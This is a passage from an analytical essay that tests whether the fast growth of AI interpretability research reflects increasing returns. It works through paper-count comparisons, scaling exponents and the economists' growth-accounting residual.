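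A shorter delay could also come from better coding tools, stricter selection of trainees, or pressure to turn blog posts into papers. Trainees in the same programme who work on AI control or evaluations would be a useful comparison, since these changes should affect them too. If only the interpretability trainees became faster, that would be fairly strong evidence that the cause was specific to their field.

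#### Reuse of tools

Tools built by interpretability researchers, as opposed to open models from outside the field, are one of the most likely sources of increasing returns. Many papers come with code, which shows whether a first-time author used TransformerLens or a sparse autoencoder trained by someone else. If hardly any first-time authors use such tools, shared tools cannot explain much of the growth.

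To test whether a tool saved time, researchers could compare similar projects before and after it became available for a particular model. This would be better evidence than widespread reuse, which would show only that the tool was popular. For example, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a collection of sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2, shortly after Gemma 2 became available to download. If Gemma Scope saved work, later projects on Gemma 2 should have taken less time or computing than similar projects on open models without such a collection. The test would work best for projects that needed sparse autoencoders anyway, because Gemma Scope may also have changed which questions people chose to study.

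### Does growth speed up with size?

One rough test using the existing counts is whether the field's percentage growth rate rises as the field gets larger, as it should if returns increase and better results attract more newcomers. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, which contains the arXiv series, describes interpretability's growth as "a steady exponential rise", which would mean the growth rate stayed constant instead of rising.

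| Period | Interpretability papers at start | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2020–2021 | 34 | 103% |
| 2021–2022 | 69 | 17% |
| 2022–2023 | 81 | 54% |
| 2023–2024 | 125 | 106% |
| 2024–2025 | 257 | 156% |

From 2021 on, interpretability passes the test because the field grew faster each time it got larger. The first row does not fit, since the field grew about as fast with 34 papers as with 125. The early counts are unreliable, but leaving out the only row that contradicts the theory would overstate the result.

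The sizes of the increases don't fit a single mechanism either. In the earlier model of increasing returns, the growth rate is proportional to the field's size raised to a small power, ε. If we use papers as a stand-in for researchers, the last two rows imply an ε of about 0.4, and the step before that implies a value about three times as high. A stable mechanism should give similar values. Even an ε of 0.4 could not last, because the model would predict an infinite number of papers by about 2028.

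The conference count also accelerated. But *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) searched a publication database for "mechanistic interpretability" and found 3 papers in 2022, 9 in 2023 and 23 in 2024. Growth there slowed slightly, from 3-fold to 2.6-fold, though the numbers are too small to be strong evidence.

#### Acceleration elsewhere

AI safety as a whole sped up in 2023 and 2024 too, so the case for acceleration specific to interpretability depends on 2025 alone. AI research as a whole was also speeding up. Contaldi found that arXiv submissions began growing faster in mid-2022, before ChatGPT, because AI research was expanding. Submissions outside computer science kept growing by about 8% a year.

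Interpretability's acceleration is unusual, though, compared with most established fields. Singh and colleagues measured each field's share of all arXiv papers and found that the shares of 66 of their 72 fields rose and fell along the same kind of curve. If p is the peak year, w is the width of the curve and z = (t − p)/w, the share is proportional to e^(−z) × e^(−e^(−z)). The share's growth rate is (e^(−z) − 1)/w, which is highest at the start and falls to zero at the peak. A typical field's percentage growth therefore slows from the beginning, whereas interpretability's rose for three years in a row.

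The comparison is limited because Singh and colleagues studied broad arXiv categories, such as combinatorics, and included only fields that had already peaked. An outside event such as the release of ChatGPT could also make a field depart from the usual curve, so increasing returns may not be the cause of the departure.

Short bursts of fast growth are common among narrower AI topics, and most do not last. Khanbayov and Kurban tested four early signs of a surge, one of which was growth of at least 2.5-fold in either of the two most recent years. In 2022, 71 topics showed all four signs, but only 19 of them had tripled by 2025. That is twice the rate for topics in general, so early momentum has some predictive value. But if fast growth usually made further growth easier, more of the 71 should have tripled.

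### The sparse autoencoder setback

Another test is to look at what happens after a setback. If sparse autoencoders made interpretability researchers more productive, the field might slow down once people learned that the method worked less well than they had hoped. In 2025, Google DeepMind reported negative results from comparing sparse autoencoders with linear probes, simple classifiers that detect a concept from a model's internal activity. According to Longterm Wiki, the probes did better on practical tasks, and DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

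The field did not slow down. Preprints rose 2.6-fold in 2025, although some of those papers must have been finished or well under way before the results came out. The 801 submissions to the July 2026 workshop are better evidence, because most of their authors had time to change their plans. Many researchers also kept working on the method. Shallow Review's *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)* lists 44 papers on sparse coding, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders, and only three on the pragmatic approach that DeepMind turned to.

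Continued growth shows that the field did not depend on DeepMind's confidence in one method, but not that returns were increasing. Demand for interpretability could have brought in newcomers whatever tools were available, and people who had spent a year learning about sparse autoencoders had reason to keep publishing about them. Some researchers may also have thought that DeepMind's results applied only to the tasks it had tested.

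A slowdown would have been just as hard to interpret. It could have meant that the field had lost a tool that made researchers more productive, or that bad news had made the subject less attractive to students and funders. Negative results can even raise productivity, because they save others from repeating the same work.

The episode also shows how paper counts can mislead. Ready-made sparse autoencoders made papers easy to produce, so they could have raised the number of papers per new author even while the field learned less from each one than it seemed to at the time. Paper counts would then show increasing returns, though there might be no such increase in the number of results that held up.

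The careers of people who entered the field through sparse autoencoders would be more informative than the totals. If their skills, code and contacts carried over to other methods, they should have kept publishing at about the same rate after switching, and faster than newcomers without that background. This would be evidence that the field had built up something useful beyond a single tool. If their output instead fell to the newcomers' level, most of the earlier gain probably came from the tool itself.

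## How much growth is left for increasing returns to explain

Nobody has yet counted how many new authors joined interpretability each year, so any estimate of increasing returns has to be indirect. One way is to use a comparison field's growth as a stand-in for the combined effect of money, access and demand, and remove it from interpretability's total growth. Increasing returns may explain some of the growth that remains.

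### Calculating residual growth

Residual growth is interpretability's growth factor divided by the comparison field's growth factor over the same years. If interpretability grew sixfold while the comparison field grew threefold, residual growth is 6/3, or 2.

Growth factors multiply, which makes it awkward to say what share of the growth is residual. In the example, sixfold growth is threefold growth times twofold growth, but 3 and 2 don't add up to 6. Their logarithms do add up:

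ln 6 = ln 3 + ln 2, or 1.79 = 1.10 + 0.69

The residual share is therefore 0.69/1.79, or 39%. This calculation weights every doubling equally, whether a field grows from 10 papers to 20 or from 100 to 200.

### Four comparisons

At the five conferences that Khanbayov and Kurban studied, papers labelled "mechanistic interpretability" rose 7.7-fold, from 13 in 2023 to 100 in 2025. All accepted papers rose 1.63-fold, from 12,121 to 19,800. Dividing the first increase by the second gives residual growth of 4.7-fold. In natural logarithms, residual growth is 2.04 − 0.49 = 1.55, or 76% of the total.

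Language-model papers are a more demanding comparison. Their number rose 3.94-fold, from 944 to 3,720, which is a logarithm of 1.37. Against this comparison, residual growth falls to 1.95-fold, and its logarithm of 0.67 is 33% of total logarithmic growth.

On arXiv, interpretability grew 5.3-fold between 2023 and 2025, while AI safety as a whole grew 4.3-fold. Dividing the first figure by the second leaves residual growth of 1.23-fold for increasing returns to explain, which is about 12% of interpretability's growth on a log scale (0.20 out of 1.66). If the comparison starts in 2021 instead, the residual share is negative, because AI safety grew faster than interpretability over the longer period.

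| Comparison | Period | Interpretability's growth | Comparison's growth | Residual growth | Share of logarithmic growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All accepted conference papers | 2023–2025 | 7.7 | 1.6 | 4.7 | 76% |
| Language-model conference papers | 2023–2025 | 7.7 | 3.9 | 1.95 | 33% |
| AI safety papers on arXiv | 2023–2025 | 5.3 | 4.3 | 1.23 | 12% |
| AI safety papers on arXiv | 2021–2025 | 9.5 | 10.9 | 0.88 | −6% |

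The results differ so much mainly because the comparisons remove different causes. Dividing by all accepted papers removes the growth of the conferences but keeps most of the effect of the language-model boom, so the 76% is weak evidence for increasing returns. Dividing by language-model papers removes much of that boom. AI safety also shared interpretability's funders and some of its recruits, and dividing by AI safety papers leaves the smallest residual. Papers on diffusion models, which had a boom of their own, rose 2.8-fold from 2023 to 2025, and dividing by them gives a residual share of 50%, between the first two rows of the table.

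The 33% figure is fragile, partly because it depends on only 13 papers in 2023. The share would be 25% if the true number were 16, and 40% if it were 10. The result also depends on the starting year. Fewer than 340 conference papers a year had a language-model keyword up to 2022, so these papers grew at least 10.9-fold between 2022 and 2025. Interpretability preprints grew 8.1-fold over the same period. Comparing preprints with conference papers is crude, but it gives a residual of at most 0.74, so interpretability outgrew language-model research only if the calculation leaves out the first year of the boom.

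The arXiv figures are less sensitive to small errors. Removing interpretability papers from the AI safety total changes the residual share from 12% to 15% for the shorter period and from −6% to −7% for the longer one. A negative share means that interpretability's growth since 2021 can be explained entirely by the causes that made AI safety grow, not that interpretability researchers became less productive. Increasing returns could still be one of those shared causes.

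### How strong increasing returns would have to be

Increasing returns of a known size produce a known amount of extra growth, so it is possible to check whether they could fill the gap. Between any two years, the scaling exponent α is the ratio of two logarithms:

α = ln(growth in papers) / ln(growth in new authors)

If the number of new interpretability authors grew 3.94-fold, as fast as the number of language-model papers, the required exponent would be 2.04/1.37, or 1.49. Each doubling of new authors would then have to produce 2.8 times as many papers. The highest exponent that Bettencourt and colleagues found in their six fields was 1.37.

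With 3.94 times as many new authors, constant returns would have taken the field from 13 conference papers to 51. With an exponent of about 1.07, the value for mathematics in the larger study of established subfields, the field would have reached 57 papers. With an exponent of 1.37, the highest in the six fields, it would have reached 85. Increasing returns would therefore account for about 15% of the logarithmic residual at the lower exponent and about three quarters at the higher one.

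The value of 1.37 may also be too high for a field the size of interpretability. It comes from years when quantum computing gained roughly 1,000 or more new authors. When quantum computing was smaller, it had constant returns. The 100 conference papers on interpretability probably had fewer than 1,000 new authors between them, though the 657 preprints may have had more.

All of this depends on the assumption about new authors, and a small change to it reverses the result. If the conference papers had 40 new authors in 2023, the assumption implies 158 in 2025. With 177 new authors that year instead, the required exponent would be 1.37, and with 308 it would be 1, which means no increasing returns. Three more papers in 2023 would also lower the exponent to 1.34.

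Other stand-ins for the growth in new authors give very different exponents.

| Stand-in for growth in new authors | Required exponent |
|---|---|
| All accepted conference papers, 2023–2025 | 4.2 |
| Language-model conference papers, 2023–2025 | 1.49 |
| AI safety papers on arXiv, 2023–2025 | 1.14 |
| AI safety papers on arXiv, 2021–2025 | 0.94 |

An exponent of 4.2 is far outside the range researchers have measured, which suggests that interpretability gained new authors much faster than the conferences gained papers. An exponent of 1.14 is ordinary for a young field and close to the value for cosmic strings, so with arXiv as the comparison, modest increasing returns could account for the whole residual since 2023.

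But the exponent of 1.14 averages two very different years, with 0.80 for 2023 to 2024 and 1.69 for 2024 to 2025. In five of the six fields that Bettencourt and colleagues studied, one exponent described the whole period. If returns were steadily increasing, the exponent should not indicate decreasing returns one year and exceptionally strong increasing returns the next. Something may have changed in 2025, or AI safety papers may be a poor proxy for how many people entered interpretability each year.

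### The economists' residual

Economists have used the same method for decades to study why countries become richer. *Resource and Output Trends in the United States since 1870* (Abramovitz, 1956) compared average US output per person in 1869–78 with the average for 1944–53. Output per person had roughly quadrupled, while a combined index of labour and capital per person had risen by only 14%. Output per unit of input must therefore have risen about 3.5-fold, which is around 90% of the logarithmic growth in output per person.

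Abramovitz found this result sobering. Economists knew little about why productivity rose, so he called the residual "some sort of measure of our ignorance" about the causes of growth. The residual fell to about 2.75-fold when he weighted labour and capital by their importance in the 1870s instead of the 1920s, because inputs then grew by 44% instead of 14%. He thought this comparison overstated the effect of the weights, because he had not also revalued output in 1870s prices.

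Hulten (2001), in *Total Factor Productivity*, explains how Robert Solow put the calculation on a firmer footing in 1957. Solow assumed that output depends on capital, labour and a factor A that raises the productivity of both. Taking logarithms and looking at changes over time gives:

growth of A = growth of output − (capital's share of income × growth of capital) − (labour's share of income × growth of labour)

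Suppose output grows by 3% a year, capital by 4% and labour by 1%. If capital receives 30% of income and labour 70%, capital accounts for 1.2 percentage points of output growth and labour for 0.7, leaving a residual of 1.1 points. The income shares serve as weights because, in a competitive market, an input's price reflects how much one more unit of it adds to output.

Interpretability research has no market prices to supply such weights. Dividing by a comparison field's growth gives that growth a weight of 1, which assumes that interpretability responded to the shared causes as strongly as the comparison field did, but it may have responded more strongly. If each 1% rise in language-model papers led to a 1.49% rise in interpretability papers, the language-model boom would explain all the growth at the conferences. The required exponent is also 1.49 because both numbers come from dividing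 the same two logarithms, so the calculation cannot distinguish strong increasing returns from strong sensitivity to the boom.

Economists also disagreed about what their residual contained. Griliches (1998), in *Productivity, R&D, and the Data Constraint*, recalls that the pioneers found its size embarrassing, yet attributed it to technical change and other gains in efficiency. Hulten lists other contents, including measurement errors, omitted causes and mistakes in the model. Random errors might cancel out, but a steady drift of authors towards the phrase "mechanistic interpretability" would be a systematic error that raises the residual every year.

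Better measurement made the economists' residual much smaller. In a later address, *The Search for the Sources of Growth*, Abramovitz (1993) called the early residual a "grab-bag" that had included education, research spending, economies of scale and the movement of workers out of low-productivity farming. Edward Denison separately estimated the contributions of education and other changes in labour quality, the movement of workers, and economies of scale for the United States from 1929 to 1982. The unexplained share of labour productivity growth fell from about 80% to 44%, and Denison attributed the rest mainly to advances in knowledge. Economies of scale, the closest equivalent of increasing returns in a research field, were only one of the items he removed from the residual.

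### Why the residual may overstate increasing returns

Residual growth includes the effect of anything that helped interpretability more than the comparison field. One obvious candidate is relabelling, where work that would previously have used another name is now called interpretability. It would not take much relabelling to account for all the residual growth. If interpretability preprints had grown only as fast as AI safety papers after 2023, there would have been about 535 in 2025 instead of 657. Relabelling would explain the whole difference if 122 of the 657 papers, or 19%, were relabelled work. For the conference count and the language-model comparison, 49 of the 100 interpretability papers would have to be relabelled work. That is a much larger share, but very few papers compared with the 19,800 those conferences accepted.

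Company spending missing from the funding records could have the same effect. Anthropic's spending on interpretability staff matters only if it made interpretability's total funding grow faster than the comparison field's. If papers rise in proportion to funding, and interpretability's funding growth factor since 2023 was 1.23 times that of AI safety as a whole, funding would explain the entire arXiv residual over that period. The records are too incomplete to rule out a difference of that size.

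Some apparent returns may also reflect spending that the calculation leaves out. Hulten notes that Solow's factor A should include only improvements that cost nothing, because the workers and equipment used in research already count as inputs. Google's sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2 made other researchers more productive, but by the same logic, a full account would subtract what Google spent to produce the autoencoders, including on computing, before crediting the rest to increasing returns.

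Fashion is harder to measure. Students may have found interpretability more exciting than other work on language models, or thought it offered better jobs. The comparison with language-model research accounts only for demand for that research in general, so any extra enthusiasm for interpretability remains part of the unexplained growth.

### Why the residual may understate increasing returns

The comparison field may also have had increasing returns. Suppose the number of new authors in AI safety grew 3.75-fold between 2023 and 2025, and increasing returns with an exponent of 1.1 produced 4.28-fold growth in papers. If the number of new authors in interpretability also grew 3.75-fold, increasing returns would have raised its output by a factor of 5.26/3.75, or 1.40. Dividing interpretability's 5.26-fold growth in papers by AI safety's 4.28-fold growth gives only 1.23, because this removes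 the increasing returns that both fields shared. A more similar comparison field is better for removing outside causes, but using it probably also removes more of the increasing returns.

Relabelling can also make the residual too small. If authors began to describe ordinary machine-learning research as AI safety, the safety count would grow without any new research, and interpretability's relative growth would look slower than it was.

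Subtracting the growth caused by funding can lead us to underestimate the effect of increasing returns, because those returns may have attracted the funding. For example, a larger field might produce better results, which attract a new funder, who pays for more researchers.

Abramovitz described a similar problem in nineteenth-century America. In a standard growth account, rising capital per worker explains about two thirds of the growth in labour productivity between 1855 and 1890, but only about a fifth between 1929 and 1966. This makes new technology appear to have mattered little in the earlier period, but Abramovitz and Paul David argued that it was the reason people invested so much capital, since railways and steam-powered factories needed expensive equipment.

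Their main evidence was capital's share of national income. If people had simply saved more while technology stayed the same, the extra capital should have earned lower returns, and its share of income should have fallen. Instead, the share rose by 41% over the century. Abramovitz thought this made it reasonable to presume that technology had increased the demand for capital, but did not prove it. He concluded that the early residual, though large, was only a lower bound on economists' ignorance, because the contributions they thought they had measured were also uncertain.

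The equivalent evidence for interpretability would be how much each additional dollar or researcher produced as funding grew. If funding grew for reasons unrelated to research opportunities, good projects should have become harder to find, and each extra grant should have produced less. If extra grants kept producing as much or more, that would suggest that funding grew because research opportunities improved. Existing grant records do not link enough papers to individual grants to test this.

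Some of these errors make the residual too large and others make it too small, and nobody knows their sizes, so the residual is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the effect of increasing returns. For example, it could be near zero despite strong increasing returns if the comparison field shared them, or large only because of fashion and new labels.

### Why there is no unique division

Causes shared with other fields and causes specific to interpretability multiply each other's effects, as access and demand do, so even perfect measurements would not settle how much of the growth to attribute to each. Similarly, the economist Richard Nelson argued, as reported in Issues in Science and Technology's *Technology and Growth*, that dividing the credit for growth among education, equipment and technology makes little sense if each makes the others more useful.

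Suppose that, in the conference figures, the shared boom multiplied interpretability papers by 3.94 and something specific to the field, such as fashion, multiplied them by 1.95. The boom alone would have added 38 papers to the original 13, and fashion alone 12. Together they added 87, so about 37 papers would not have appeared without both causes.

| Way of assigning credit | Papers credited to fashion | Share of the 87 added papers |
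|---|---|---|
| What fashion would have added alone | 12 | 14% |
| What would be missing without fashion | 49 | 56% |

Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The logarithmic share of 33% lies between them because logarithms divide the joint effect by a fixed rule. The rule is convenient because its shares always add up to 100%, but nothing about how research works makes it the right one.

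Increasing returns are even harder to separate from the other causes, because they have no effect unless the field grows. If the number of people joining each year had stayed at its 2023 level, papers per new author would have stayed the same whatever the exponent. So if increasing returns had produced the factor of 1.95, they would have added no papers by themselves, but 49 of the 87 added papers would have been missing without them. The zero is more informative for a historian asking what started the growth. A funder deciding whether to bring more people into a field needs the 49, because it includes the extra output that becomes possible once those people arrive.
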